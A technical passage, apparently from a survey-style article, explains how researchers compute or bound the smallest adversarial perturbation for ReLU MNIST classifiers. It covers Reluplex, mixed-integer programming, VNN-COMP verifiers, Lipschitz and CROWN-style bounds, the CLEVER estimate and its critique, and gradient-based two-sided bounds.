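When both units are on, the margin is x₁ − 5x₂ + 3.3. At the image (0.5, 0.5), this formula gives 1.3 instead of the true margin of 0.7, because the image lies outside the region where both units are on. The gradient is (1, −5), with ℓ2 length √26 = 5.10, so the shortest step that brings the formula to zero is −1.3·(1, −5)/26 = (−0.05, 0.25). This step ends at (0.45, 0.75), where x₂ is above 0.6, so both units are on and the formula is valid. The distance is 1.3/5.10 = 0.255, about half the 0.495 from the gradient step with the second unit off.

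The same method gives a distance of 1.3/6 = 0.217 in ℓ∞ and 1.3/5 = 0.26 in ℓ1, where the smallest perturbation brightens x₂ alone.

Here the closest point on each tie line happened to lie inside its own region. When it doesn't, the solver has to add the region's sides and the pixel limits as constraints. This gives a linear program for ℓ1 and ℓ∞ and a quadratic program for ℓ2, and solvers handle both quickly even with 784 pixels.

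### Why the search is hard

A network with n hidden ReLUs has up to 2ⁿ patterns of active and inactive units. Carlini and colleagues' network has three layers of 24 units, which allows about 5 × 10²¹ patterns. Many of these can't occur for any input, but a solver has to establish which ones.

The yes-or-no version of the problem is to decide whether any image within a given distance gets a different label. Carlini and colleagues cite an earlier proof that this problem is NP-complete. Given the on/off pattern, solving one linear program is enough to check a "yes" quickly. But a method that quickly found the answer for every network would also quickly solve every other problem whose solutions are quick to check, including many for which decades of work have produced no fast method. Finding the exact minimum is at least as hard, since it answers the yes-or-no question for every distance.

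A ReLU network can encode a logic puzzle, which shows where the difficulty comes from. The puzzle has true/false variables and a list of clauses, such as "A or B or not C", that must all hold. Each variable is represented by a pixel, with 1 for true and 0 for false. If a, b and c are the values of a clause's three terms, where "not C" counts as one minus C's pixel, then 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c) is 1 when the clause holds and 0 when it fails. A second kind of unit computes x − ReLU(2x − 1), the distance from a pixel's value x to the nearer of 0 and 1.

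The network adds up the clause values and subtracts these distances. The total equals the number of clauses only if every pixel is exactly 0 or 1 and every clause holds. The network changes its answer when the total reaches that number. If every pixel in the starting image is 0.5, an adversarial image exists within an ℓ∞ distance of 0.5 exactly when the puzzle has a solution.

NP-completeness can't be used to predict how long the computation will take for a particular MNIST image, because digit classifiers don't encode logic puzzles. In practice, the times vary enormously, even between images on the same network.

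### Binary search over the radius

Carlini and colleagues used a solver called Reluplex, which extends the simplex method for linear programs. It first satisfies the network's linear equations, then repairs the ReLU relations that the current solution violates. It splits a unit into its on and off cases only when the repairs keep failing. For a given radius, Reluplex either returns an adversarial image or proves that none exists. Repeating the question at different radii narrows down the distance:

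```
low = 0
high = the distance found by an attack
while high - low > 0.001:
    mid = (low + high) / 2
    ask for an adversarial image within distance mid of x
    if the solver returns one: high = mid
    if it proves there is none: low = mid
return high
```

This search resembles the earlier bisection along a gradient direction, but it can't skip a crossing of the decision boundary, because each query covers every direction and, if a ball of one radius contains an adversarial image, so does every larger ball.

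On the two-pixel network in ℓ∞, the gradient step gives a starting value of 0.35. The first query, at 0.175, produces a proof. The next two, at 0.263 and 0.219, produce adversarial images, and the fourth, at 0.197, produces a proof. The distance is now between 0.197 and 0.219, and five more queries narrow the interval to less than 0.001 around the true value of 0.217.

Each query on a real network can be slow, so a good attack saves time by lowering the starting value. Reaching a precision of 0.001 takes six queries from an ℓ∞ distance of 0.042 and 13 from an ℓ1 distance of 7.5. The ℓ1 queries are also harder, because Reluplex has to express the absolute value of each pixel's change with a ReLU, |d| = ReLU(2d) − d, which adds 784 units to the problem.

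### How close the Carlini–Wagner attack came

Carlini and colleagues trained their network to 97% accuracy and chose ten test images. For each one they searched for the closest image in each of the nine wrong classes, which makes 90 runs per norm. They repeated the experiment on a second network with the same layers, trained adversarially. The mean distances were:

| Network | Norm | Runs finished | Attack, finished runs | Exact, finished runs | Attack, all 90 | Best found, all 90 |
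|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | ℓ∞ | 38 | 0.042 | 0.038 | 0.063 | 0.061 |
| Ordinary | ℓ1 | 6 | 1.94 | 1.73 | 7.55 | 7.49 |
| Adversarially trained | ℓ∞ | 81 | 0.211 | 0.193 | 0.219 | 0.203 |
| Adversarially trained | ℓ1 | 64 | 6.44 | 6.36 | 8.19 | 8.13 |

The mean exact ℓ∞ distance of 0.038 is about ten grey levels. The gap between the attack's distance and the exact distance, computed for each run and then averaged, was 11.6% on both networks. For ℓ1 on the adversarially trained network, it was 6.3%.

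Some gaps were much larger than the average. In many runs the exact perturbation was 30% or 40% smaller than the attack's, and these large gaps were concentrated in particular images. For one image of a 9 on the adversarially trained network, the exact distances were 21% to 47% smaller, depending on the target. Carlini and colleagues traced the worst cases to gradient descent initially moving away from the closest adversarial image and settling in a worse local minimum, as it did in the two-pixel network.

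A small step from the original towards the known answer was enough to put the attack on the right path. Random steps didn't help much, although random starts work well in the two-pixel network.

These are targeted distances, averaged over all nine wrong digits, so the untargeted distances must be smaller on average. They were also measured on a very small network. On Carlini and Wagner's convolutional network, the attack's mean ℓ∞ distance for the average class was 0.16, compared with 0.063 on this one, so 0.038 is a poor estimate for MNIST classifiers in general.

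### What time-outs do to the averages

When a run timed out, Carlini and colleagues recorded the smallest adversarial distance found so far. The 0.061 in the table therefore averages 38 exact distances and 52 upper bounds. The two means imply that the unfinished runs averaged 0.078 for both the attack and the best distance found, so the solver had barely improved on its starting point. Including these runs lowers the average gap from 11.6% to 6.0%, a drop that reflects the time limit more than the strength of the attack.

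Leaving out the unfinished runs probably makes the mean distance too low, because the finished runs are mostly the ones with a close boundary. The attack's mean distance was 0.042 where the solver finished and 0.078 where it didn't. The true mean over all 90 runs is at most 0.061 and probably well above 0.038. If the attack also overshot by about 12% on the unfinished runs, the true mean would be about 0.056.

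To measure the effect of adversarial training, Carlini and colleagues compared only the 35 runs that finished on both networks. The mean exact distance rose by a factor of 4.2, from 0.039 to 0.165. The paper also calls this a 423% improvement, but the increase is 323%. In 7 of the 35 runs, the distance fell by an average of 12.8%.

The attack's means for these runs were 0.042 and 0.18, a factor of 4.3, so in this case the attack alone would have measured the gain almost correctly. The exact search also proves that no future attack can undo the gain on these runs, but the proof doesn't extend to other images or larger networks.

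### One optimisation problem instead of many queries

A mixed-integer program can search for the minimum directly. It is a linear program in which some variables may take only whole-number values, and here each of those variables records whether a hidden unit is on. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, describe the encoding. Let a be a unit's input and y = ReLU(a) its output, and suppose that a always lies between a negative number l and a positive number u. With a variable s that is either 0 or 1, the unit is equivalent to four inequalities:

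- y ≥ 0
- y ≥ a
- y ≤ u·s
- y ≤ a − l·(1 − s)

If s = 1, the last inequality becomes y ≤ a. Together with y ≥ a, it forces y = a, and y ≥ 0 then requires a to be non-negative. The third inequality has no effect, since y can't exceed u. If s = 0, the third inequality becomes y ≤ 0, so y = 0 and a can't be positive. The last inequality becomes y ≤ a − l, which always holds because a is at least l.

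The remaining constraints are already linear. The target's logit must be at least as high as every other logit, and each pixel must stay between 0 and 1. For ℓ∞, the program minimises a new variable t that is at least as large as δᵢ and −δᵢ for every pixel. For ℓ1, each pixel has its own t, and the program minimises their sum. Neither norm needs more on/off variables, whereas Reluplex needed 784 extra ReLUs for ℓ1. For ℓ2, the objective is a sum of squares, so it needs a quadratic solver.

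Solvers handle such problems by branch and bound. They first let every s take any value between 0 and 1, which turns the problem into a linear program. This relaxed problem allows solutions that the real network does not, so its minimum is a lower bound on the distance. The solver then picks one unit, creates one subproblem with s = 0 and another with s = 1, and continues splitting. If a subproblem's lower bound is above the best adversarial distance found so far, the solver can discard all the regions inside it. The search ends when the lowest remaining bound meets the best adversarial distance. If the solver stops early, the minimum distance lies between those two numbers.

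### The limits on each unit

The speed of this search depends heavily on l and u. If u is zero or less, the unit is always off, and if l is zero or more, it is always on. Either way, it needs no on/off variable. Tjeng and colleagues call such units stable and the rest unstable.

In the two-pixel network, a search within an ℓ∞ radius of 0.3 keeps both pixels between 0.2 and 0.8. The first unit's input is then between 0.2 and 1.4, so it is always on. The second unit's input is between −0.4 and 0.2, so it can be on or off, and it is the only unit that needs an on/off variable. At a radius of 0.1, the second unit's input can't rise above 0, so both units are stable and the problem is linear.

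Loose limits can make the relaxed problem useless. If the limits are based only on pixels lying between 0 and 1, the second unit's input ranges from −0.6 to 0.4. When s can be fractional, the four inequalities allow an output of up to 0.4·x₂, which is 0.2 at the original image, where the true output is 0. The relaxed margin there can be as low as 0.8 − 6·0.2 − 0.1 = −0.5, while the true margin is 0.7. The unmodified digit therefore already counts as misclassified in the relaxed problem, and the first lower bound on the distance is zero.

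The quickest way to find l and u is interval arithmetic, which multiplies each weight by whichever end of its input's range gives the extreme result. It treats the inputs as independent, so the ranges become too wide in deeper layers. Solving a linear program for each bound gives a narrower range but takes longer. Tjeng and colleagues start with interval arithmetic and solve the linear programs only for the units still unstable after that. They also drop any wrong class whose logit can never be the highest.

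Better inequalities also help. The four inequalities treat a unit's input as a single number, although it is a weighted sum of many. Treating every term separately gives the tightest relaxation of a unit, but requires many extra variables or exponentially many inequalities. In *Partition-Based Formulations for Mixed-Integer Optimization of Trained ReLU Neural Networks*, Tsay, Thebelt and colleagues (2021) compromise by dividing the terms into a few groups. On a set of tasks that included finding the smallest ℓ1 perturbation, their encoding solved 25% more problems within an hour than the standard one, and was on average 2.2 times as fast on the problems it solved.

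### Exact distances with mixed-integer programming

An early version of Tjeng and colleagues' paper reports exact ℓ1 distances for two small MNIST networks. Like Carlini and colleagues, they used ten images and nine targets each. The solver finished all 90 runs on both networks:

| | First network | Second network (three hidden layers) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean ℓ1 distance | 7.36 | 7.74 |
| Median ℓ1 distance | 6.37 | 7.52 |
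| Smallest and largest | 0.40 and 38.4 | 1.13 and 16.4 |
| Mean distance as mean absolute change per pixel | 0.0094 | 0.0099 |
| Median solving time | 17 seconds | 19 minutes |
| Longest solving time | 1 hour | 11 hours |

On these networks, a perturbation "under 0.01 of the pixel range" is therefore enough on average to reach a chosen wrong digit, if 0.01 means the mean absolute change per pixel. No better attack could change these numbers. The claim isn't true of every image and target, since the largest distance on the first network, 38.4, is a mean absolute change of 0.049.

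The running time depends on how many numbers the solver can vary. When Tjeng and colleagues allowed only blurring perturbations, which have 24 free parameters instead of 784, the median time on the second network fell to 4.9 seconds.

In the final version of their paper, Tjeng and colleagues compared their solver with Reluplex on two networks, one with two hidden layers of 20 units and one with three. For each correctly classified image among the first 100 in the test set, they computed the exact distance to a target class. Their solver was 100 to 1,000 times faster in ℓ∞. The Reluplex times came from an earlier paper, whose networks, images and single-threaded setting they matched. The hardware may have differed, but that is unlikely to explain a difference this large. The exact distances were also well above the best lower bounds from faster, incomplete methods, and the gap was wider for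 the deeper network.

### An exact point on the robustness curve

For larger networks, checking a single perturbation size is easier than finding the smallest adversarial perturbation. Tjeng and colleagues analysed a convolutional MNIST network with more than 4,000 hidden units, whereas the largest MNIST network in earlier complete verification had 200. Its designers had trained it for certified robustness at an ℓ∞ perturbation size of 0.1. At that size, the solver found an adversarial image for 4.38% of the test images and proved that none existed for the other 95.62%.

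No image was left undecided, so 95.62% is the exact value of this network's robustness–perturbation curve at 0.1. The best earlier guarantee was 94.18%, because the older method couldn't prove that another 1.44% of the test images were safe.

The network's training made this possible by keeping most hidden units provably stable within 0.1 of a typical image, which leaves few on/off variables. Beyond a radius of 0.102, the number of unstable units rises sharply. An exact answer at 0.1 therefore doesn't guarantee that the exact distance is feasible to compute for images farther from the decision boundary.

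Stable units may also explain why Reluplex finished 81 ℓ∞ runs on Carlini and colleagues' adversarially trained network but only 38 on the ordinary one. They looked for an explanation by counting the units that switched between each original image and its adversarial version, and found no significant difference between the two networks. But each count compares only two images, while the solver has to cover every image within the radius.

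The effect of time-outs is easier to see in robust accuracy than in mean distances. On a network with one hidden layer of 500 units, also trained to withstand changes of 0.1, Tjeng and colleagues' solver reached its 20-minute limit on 16.45% of the images, so the network's error under attack was between 14.36% and 30.81%. They then set the smallest 80% of the first layer's weights and the smallest 25% of the second layer's to zero. The resulting network was much easier to check, and the range for its error under attack was only 15.03% to 18.26%. Its ordinary test error was 4.22%, compared with 4.18% for the original network.

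Exact distances can also show where an attack fails. For convolutional networks trained at several values of ε, Tjeng and colleagues grouped the vulnerable images by their exact ℓ∞ distance and ran PGD once on each from a random start. PGD nearly always succeeded when the boundary was close, but its success rate dropped steeply as the distance approached ε. If the boundary lies just within ε of many images, a network could therefore look robust under PGD when it is not.

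### Complete verifiers in 2025 and 2026

Most current work on complete verification checks one perturbation size at a time, and the field's annual competition follows the same format. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes the rules. Each problem consists of a network, a property such as robustness of one MNIST image at a given ε, and a time limit. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, with no bonus for finding the smallest counterexample. It earns nothing for a time-out and loses 150 points for a wrong answer.

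The time limits for one set of problems may add up to at most six hours, so a set with one query for each of 100 images allows 3.6 minutes per query. Narrowing the ℓ∞ distance from a range of width 0.1 to one of width 0.001 takes seven queries, or up to 25 minutes per image at that limit.

The winner in 2025, α,β-CROWN, bounds the logits with linear functions, which is fast on GPUs, and splits units into on and off cases when the bounds are too loose. For smaller networks it still uses the mixed-integer encoding, with tighter bounds on each unit. *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) also builds on Tjeng and colleagues' encoding, but tries to verify several images together and then checks any that may not be robust individually. In the worst case, the time still grows exponentially with the number of unstable units.

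Researchers still compute distances, or narrow intervals containing them, as Bosman and colleagues did in 2025. *On Integer Programming for the Binarized Neural Network Verification Problem* (2025) covers nine MNIST networks whose weights and hidden outputs take only two values. For each network, it tests one image of each digit at six ℓ1 perturbation sizes, which can narrow down each image's distance to the decision boundary.

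The direct minimisation is also still used, mainly as a hard test problem. *Responsible Machine Learning via Mixed-Integer Optimization* (2025) describes it as exact but computationally intensive. In *FormuEvo*, Yuan, Peng and colleagues (2026) used a language model to rewrite mixed-integer programs so that solvers finish sooner. One of their tasks was to find the smallest ℓ1 perturbation that makes a ReLU network choose a given class. Their best speed-up across all tasks was a factor of 5.5, which would help with a run of a few hours, but in the worst case a few more unstable units could cancel it.

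*Conv-Reluplex* (2026) extends Reluplex to convolutional networks and checks a single handwritten 6 at a series of radii. It finds adversarial examples among the network's intermediate values and converts them back into images, so its radii don't appear to be distances in pixel space.

Even an exact answer depends on the arithmetic of the computer that runs the network. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) shows this with an MNIST network that other researchers had used to evaluate Tjeng and colleagues' verifier. The experimenters added hidden units that detect rounding differences between computing environments and change the network's behaviour accordingly. One modified network had 98.11% accuracy in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic. State-of-the-art verifiers failed to account for all the environments in which such networks might run. An ordinary network has no such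 detector, so rounding should move its boundary by far less than the 0.001 precision of Carlini and colleagues' search. But a proof about a network from an untrusted source may not hold on the machine that runs it.

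## What distance can be guaranteed without an exact search?

The current margin and a limit on how fast it can fall are enough to compute a lower bound on the distance to the boundary, without searching through the network's regions. For the image (0.5, 0.5) on the two-pixel network, the exact ℓ2 distance is 0.255, and these methods guarantee between 0.071 and 0.236, depending on how tight the limit is. Methods that estimate the limit from random samples apply to much larger networks, but their results can exceed the true distance.

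### The margin divided by its steepest slope

If the margin never changes by more than L per unit of distance, an image with margin m is at least m/L from the boundary, because a shorter perturbation can't reduce the margin to zero. L is the margin's Lipschitz constant. For perturbations measured in a p-norm, it is the largest dual norm of the margin's input gradient at any input. With ten classes, each wrong class has its own margin and its own L, and the guaranteed distance is the smallest of the nine values of m/L.

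Inside the pixel limits, the two-pixel network has three regions, with gradients (1, 1), (1, −5) and (0, 0). The longest gradient has length √26 = 5.10, so the guaranteed distance at (0.5, 0.5) is 0.7/5.10 = 0.137, just over half the exact distance. The second hidden unit is off for at least the first 0.1 in every direction, and while it is off the margin can't fall faster than 1.41 per unit of distance. The guarantee is smaller than the exact distance because the bound assumes a rate of 5.10 from the start.

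A real network has too many regions to list every gradient, so Szegedy and colleagues computed a Lipschitz constant for each layer and multiplied them. In the two-pixel network, the first layer can stretch a change by a factor of up to 1.618, the ReLUs don't stretch it, and the output weights (1, −6) have length 6.08. The product, 9.84, guarantees a distance of only 0.071 to the decision boundary. The first layer stretches a change most when both pixels brighten, which raises both hidden units, but the output responds most when one unit rises and the other falls. Multiplying the constants assumes that a single change can do both, which none can, and every extra layer adds another assumption of this kind.

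In *Lower bounds on the robustness to adversarial perturbations*, Peck, Roels and colleagues (2017) derived bounds that are also built up one layer at a time. Their experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10 found no adversarial perturbation smaller than the bounds. A reviewer for NeurIPS (2017), the conference that published the paper, objected that perturbations from the fast gradient sign method were several orders of magnitude larger than the guarantees, and suggested that either the bounds were too loose or the attack was too weak. In MNIST comparisons by Carlini and Wagner and by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, the attack's perturbations were only a few times larger than necessary, so loose bounds probably account for most of the gap.

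### Limits that hold only near the image

An ideal robust classifier is almost constant over large regions and changes sharply between them. As Hein and Andriushchenko point out, the sharp transitions then determine the global L, even for an image far from any of them. They replaced it with a local constant. Let Lⱼ(R) be the largest dual norm of the gradient of the margin mⱼ at any point within distance R of the image. The guaranteed distance is

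the smaller of R and the minimum of mⱼ / Lⱼ(R) over the wrong classes j.

The proof follows the straight line from the image to the perturbed image. The change in the margin is the integral of the gradient's effect along that line, and Hölder's inequality bounds the effect at each point. If the perturbation is no longer than R, the line stays within the ball of radius R, so Lⱼ(R) is a valid bound along the whole line. Every R gives a valid guarantee, but a small R caps the guaranteed distance, while a large R may include steeper gradients that reduce it. A binary search finds the best compromise.

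Hein and Andriushchenko's proof required the logits to be continuously differentiable. Weng, Zhang and colleagues extended it to ReLU networks in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018) by using one-sided slopes where the gradient jumps.

How much a local L improves the guarantee depends on the image. At (0.5, 0.2), the two-pixel network has a margin of 0.4, and the steep region is 0.4 away. The global L guarantees a distance of 0.078. With R = 0.3, the local L is 1.41, which guarantees 0.283, the exact distance. At (0.5, 0.5), the steep region begins only 0.1 away, so any R large enough to improve on the global guarantee includes it, and the guarantee stays at 0.137. Bounding the first 0.1 of the path separately from the rest gives a larger guarantee. The first 0.1 can remove at most 0.14 of the margin, and removing the remaining 0.56 takes at least another 0.11, so the boundary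 is at least 0.210 away.

For a network with one hidden layer, Hein and Andriushchenko derive a formula that bounds Lⱼ(R) without sampling. They use softplus units, a smooth version of ReLU whose slope rises from 0 to 1. Within ℓ2 distance R, a unit's input can change by at most R times the norm of its weight vector, which limits its slope from both sides. The formula adds the contributions of all pairs of hidden units to the squared gradient norm, taking the worst case for each pair. The bound is loose because the formula can assume a unit's highest slope in one pair and its lowest in another. The method works for deeper networks in principle, but the amount of computation grows quickly because it has to follow almost every path through the network separately.

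On MNIST networks with 1,024 hidden units, the global guarantee from the layer product averaged 0.69 of the local guarantee without regularisation, 0.68 with weight decay and 0.48 with dropout. With the paper's own method, Cross-Lipschitz regularisation, it averaged only 0.21. This method adds a penalty to the training loss equal to the average squared difference between the gradients of two logits at the training images. The penalty flattens the margins near the data but doesn't directly constrain them elsewhere, which may be why the global guarantee is smallest relative to the local one under this method.

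Cross-Lipschitz regularisation increased both the guaranteed distances and the distances an attack found on MNIST, with similar or better test accuracy. For one image of a 1, the attack's ℓ2 change was 2.6 with this regularisation, compared with 1.2 with weight decay and 1.1 with dropout. The penalty does not certify a distance, because it measures gradients only at the training images. Each test image still needs its own calculation.

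### Straight lines around each ReLU

A Lipschitz bound keeps only the length of the steepest gradient and discards its direction. Linear relaxation keeps the direction. Suppose that within some distance r of the image, a ReLU's input a always lies between a negative number l and a positive number u. The ReLU's output is then never above the line

u·(a − l) / (u − l),

which joins the two ends of its graph, and never below λ·a for any λ between 0 and 1. To find a lower limit on the margin, the method replaces each ReLU with the upper line if its output lowers the margin and with the lower line if it raises it. The result is a linear function of the pixels that is never above the true margin. Its minimum within distance r follows exactly from Hölder's inequality, with no search. If that minimum is positive, the image is safe up to r.

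Take r = 0.2 on the two-pixel network. The first unit is always on. The second unit's input is between −0.3 and 0.1, so its output is at most 0.25·(a + 0.3). Substituting this line gives

g(x₁, x₂) ≥ x₁ − 0.5x₂ + 0.15.

At (0.5, 0.5), the right-hand side is 0.4 and its gradient has length 1.12, so it can fall by at most 0.22 within a distance of 0.2. The margin therefore stays above 0.17, and no perturbation of size 0.2 or less can change the image's classification.

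At r = 0.25, the second unit's input ranges more widely and the upper line becomes steeper. The lower bound on the margin is then −0.07, so the proof fails, even though no adversarial image exists within 0.25. The largest radius the method can certify, found by binary search, is 0.236, or 93% of the exact distance.

*Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (2018) generalizes this calculation in a method called CROWN, which works through many layers and also covers tanh, sigmoid and arctan units. An earlier method, Fast-Lin, is the special case in which the upper and lower lines have the same slope. CROWN can choose a different lower slope for each unit. The flat line λ = 0 is exact over nine tenths of the range if a unit's input lies between −0.9 and 0.1, and the line λ = 1 is exact over nine tenths if the input lies between −0.1 and 0.9. The paper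 reports that choosing the slope this way gives larger certified distances than Fast-Lin. The choice makes no difference in the two-pixel example, because only the upper line affects the result there.

Relaxations lose accuracy with depth because the slack in one layer widens the input ranges in the next. Tjeng and colleagues found a wider gap between bounds and exact distances on the deeper of their two small networks, which fits this explanation. Training can reduce the gap. On their convolutional network trained for certified robustness, the best earlier guarantee was less than two percentage points below the exact figure. The complete verifier α,β-CROWN starts from linear bounds of this kind.

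### CLEVER's sampled estimate

In 2018, certificates were practical only for small networks. Weng and colleagues wanted a robustness measure that didn't depend on any attack and would also work for large ImageNet networks. Their method, CLEVER, keeps the formula mⱼ / Lⱼ(R) but estimates Lⱼ(R) from gradients at random points:

```
for each wrong class j:
    repeat 500 times:
        draw 1,024 random points within distance R of x
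        record the largest dual norm of the gradient of m[j]
    fit a reverse Weibull distribution to the 500 records
    L = the upper end point of that distribution
    score[j] = min(m[j] / L, R)
return the smallest score
```

The largest of a finite set of samples usually falls short of the true maximum, so CLEVER extrapolates. By a theorem in extreme value theory, if the suitably rescaled maximum of many independent samples has a limiting distribution, that distribution belongs to one of three families. Weng and colleagues chose the reverse Weibull family, which has a finite upper end point, because the gradient norm of a Lipschitz function is bounded. They estimated the end point by maximum likelihood.

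A goodness-of-fit test failed to reject the reverse Weibull distribution for nearly all the images examined. But the test only compares the distribution with gradients that the sampling found, so it can't rule out a steep region that no sample reached.

An earlier sampling method, which estimated L from the slopes between pairs of random points, did much worse. For the convolutional MNIST network and the least likely class, its average ℓ2 score was 9.9, while the Carlini–Wagner attack reached that class at a distance of 2.4. In 784 dimensions, the slope in a random direction is typically about 1/28 of the gradient's length, so these slopes greatly underestimate L. Sampling the gradient norm avoids this problem.

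The average untargeted results on 100 MNIST images were:

| Network | Carlini–Wagner, ℓ2 | CLEVER, ℓ2 | Iterated gradient sign, ℓ∞ | CLEVER, ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer | 1.113 | 0.819 | 0.178 | 0.041 |
| Convolutional | 1.500 | 0.721 | 0.288 | 0.057 |
| Convolutional, defensively distilled | 1.548 | 0.865 | 0.283 | 0.063 |
| Convolutional, bounded ReLU | 1.337 | 0.833 | 0.285 | 0.065 |

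Every average score is below the attack's average distance, as a lower bound should be. Weng and colleagues took the higher scores of the last two networks as a sign that those networks' defences worked. However, the attack's mean ℓ2 distance fell from 1.500 to 1.337 for bounded ReLU, which caps each unit's output, and this suggests that the defence made that network less robust.

The targeted results, for 500 test images, include averages that can't be lower bounds:

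| Network and target class | Carlini–Wagner, ℓ2 | CLEVER, ℓ2 |
|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer, most likely wrong class | 1.128 | 1.383 |
| Bounded ReLU, most likely wrong class | 1.404 | 1.583 |
| Bounded ReLU, random class | 1.923 | 2.565 |
| Bounded ReLU, least likely class | 2.349 | 3.312 |

The middle column gives distances at which the attack found adversarial images. The scores are for the same images and targets, so a higher mean score proves that CLEVER overstated the distance for at least some of them. One possible reason in the bounded-ReLU network is that each unit has zero slope below zero and above its cap, so random noise may push many units into ranges where they contribute nothing to the gradient.

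The same failure can occur on an ordinary ReLU network. Suppose the two-pixel network receives a 784-pixel image and ignores the other 782 pixels. The exact distance is still 0.255. If CLEVER samples within R = 0.5, only about one point in a hundred million lies in the steep region, where the second hidden unit is on. With 512,000 samples, the chance of finding that region is less than 1%. Every sampled gradient would almost certainly have length 1.41, and the score would be 0.495, nearly twice the true distance. With R = 5, the value Weng and colleagues used, the sampling would easily find the steep region and the score would be 0.137, a valid lower bound, but the output would not show which of the two cases had occurred.

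### Goodfellow's objection and the reply

Goodfellow (2018) pointed out in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". His counterexample puts a staircase function in front of an ordinary, fragile network. The staircase rounds each pixel to one of 255 levels, which hardly changes the predictions. But it is flat almost everywhere, so every gradient CLEVER samples is zero and CLEVER treats the network as constant.

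A staircase function has jumps, so it isn't Lipschitz continuous and CLEVER's theory doesn't cover it. Goodfellow therefore replaced each jump with a steep ramp, which makes the function Lipschitz continuous with a huge Lipschitz constant L. The narrower the ramps, the less likely CLEVER is to sample one. With 784 pixels and 512,000 samples, the ramps would have to take up well under a billionth of each step for CLEVER to reliably miss them all.

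Goodfellow also argued that the theory's conditions can't hold exactly on a computer. Rounding makes every non-constant function change in small jumps, and a saturated sigmoid unit can have a gradient that rounds to zero. CLEVER doesn't detect this, so a high score may mean either that the network is robust or that the measurement failed. Attacks that follow gradients have the same weakness, which Goodfellow calls gradient masking.

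Weng, Zhang and colleagues replied later that year in *On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018). They pointed out that CLEVER uses logits, so a saturated softmax doesn't affect it, and that its random samples are likely to escape a small area of misleading gradients. They also intended CLEVER for designers who know how their network processes an image. Such a designer can apply the staircase function in the forward pass but treat its slope as 1 during backpropagation, because its output is nearly equal to its input.

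They tested this substitution on an ImageNet network with two input transformations that hide gradients. For random target classes, the average ℓ2 score was 0.356 without a transformation, 0.262 when each colour channel had only 3 bits, and 0.278 with JPEG compression. Hiding the gradients therefore didn't inflate the score. The Carlini–Wagner attack's mean distance for the same images was 0.528.

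This answers the staircase example when the evaluator knows about the staircase. The estimate is still not a bound, because sampling can miss a steep region even when there is no staircase, as the 784-pixel example shows. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) sided with Goodfellow and described CLEVER as a statistical approximation with a soundness problem. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018) included CLEVER in its software library and stated that the method relies on an estimate. The review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) still presented CLEVER as a way to estimate the local Lipschitz constant by sampling.

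Weng and colleagues' reply also introduced a second-order score for networks with smooth units. Let b be the length of the margin's gradient at the image and a the largest norm of its second-derivative matrix within the ball. The margin after a perturbation of ℓ2 size r is at least m − b·r − a·r²/2, which stays non-negative up to

r = (−b + √(b² + 2a·m)) / a.

The formula gives a guarantee if a is known, subject to the same cap at R. CLEVER estimates a by sampling, so this score is also an estimate. On a CIFAR-10 network with tanh units, the first-order score averaged 0.024 for the most likely wrong class and 0.049 for a random class. The second-order score averaged 0.026 and 0.036 for the same classes, and the attack's mean distances were 0.101 and 0.264.

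### A gradient search with a bounded error

The gradient points towards the nearest part of the boundary if the image is close enough and the boundary is smooth. Brau, Rossolini and colleagues (2022), in *On the Minimal Adversarial Perturbation for Deep Neural Networks*, turned this into a two-sided bound on the ℓ2 distance d. Let t be the distance from the image to its first boundary crossing along the gradient line, in the direction that lowers the margin. Dividing the margin by the gradient norm gives a first approximation to t, and a line search finds t itself. For any ρ between √2 and 2, there is a distance σ(ρ) such that every image closer to the boundary than σ(ρ) satisfies

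t/ρ ≤ d ≤ t.

The upper bound holds because t is the length of a perturbation that reaches the boundary. The lower bound relies on the image being near a smooth boundary. In that case, the gradient at the image makes only a small angle α with the direction to the nearest boundary point, and the boundary around that point fits between two closely spaced parallel planes. A line along the gradient must therefore cross the boundary within a distance of 2·cos(α)·d.

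The proof requires a smooth margin function, a boundary of finite extent, and a gradient that is never zero on the boundary. ReLU networks aren't smooth, but Brau and colleagues argue that a smooth function can replace one on a computer with finite precision. They show that for ρ = 1.461, σ is at least 0.135 times the smallest gradient length near the boundary, divided by the largest norm of the second-derivative matrix there. A linear classifier has no curvature, so its σ is infinite. For a deep network, computing the smallest gradient length and the largest matrix norm would itself require a search over the whole neighbourhood of the boundary.

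In the two-pixel network, the guarantee can fail outside σ. From (0.5, 0.5), t is 0.495, and dividing it by 1.461 gives 0.339, which is more than the true distance of 0.255.

Brau and colleagues tried two ways of choosing the line to search along. Closest Boundary searches along a separate gradient for each of the nine wrong classes and keeps the shortest result. Fast Outer Boundary searches once, along the gradient of the margin over the strongest wrong class. They used either Newton's method or bisection for the line search. Their bisection first halves a long step several times and keeps the shortest length that crosses the boundary, which reduces the risk of returning a later crossing instead of the first.

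On an MNIST network with a 1% test error, the mean distances were:

| Method | Mean ℓ2 distance |
|---|---|
| Fast Outer Boundary, bisection | 1.804 |
| DeepFool | 1.707 |
| Closest Boundary, bisection | 1.645 |
| Reference search | 1.325 |

Closest Boundary's mean distance was 24% above the reference, but the error was smaller for images near the boundary. Brau and colleagues estimated σ(ρ) as the smallest reference distance at which t/d exceeded ρ in a random 60% of the test images. With Closest Boundary and bisection, this was 0.37 for ρ = √2, 0.59 for ρ = 1.461 and 0.72 for ρ = 2. Since d is never larger than t, an image with t below σ must also have d below σ, so d is at least t/ρ. If σ(1.461) really were 0.59, an image with t = 0.5 would be at least 0.34 from the boundary. Most images are farther than 0.59 from the boundary, so the bound wouldn't apply to them. Brau and colleagues normalised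 their images and may have measured distances afterwards, so these numbers may not be in pixel units.

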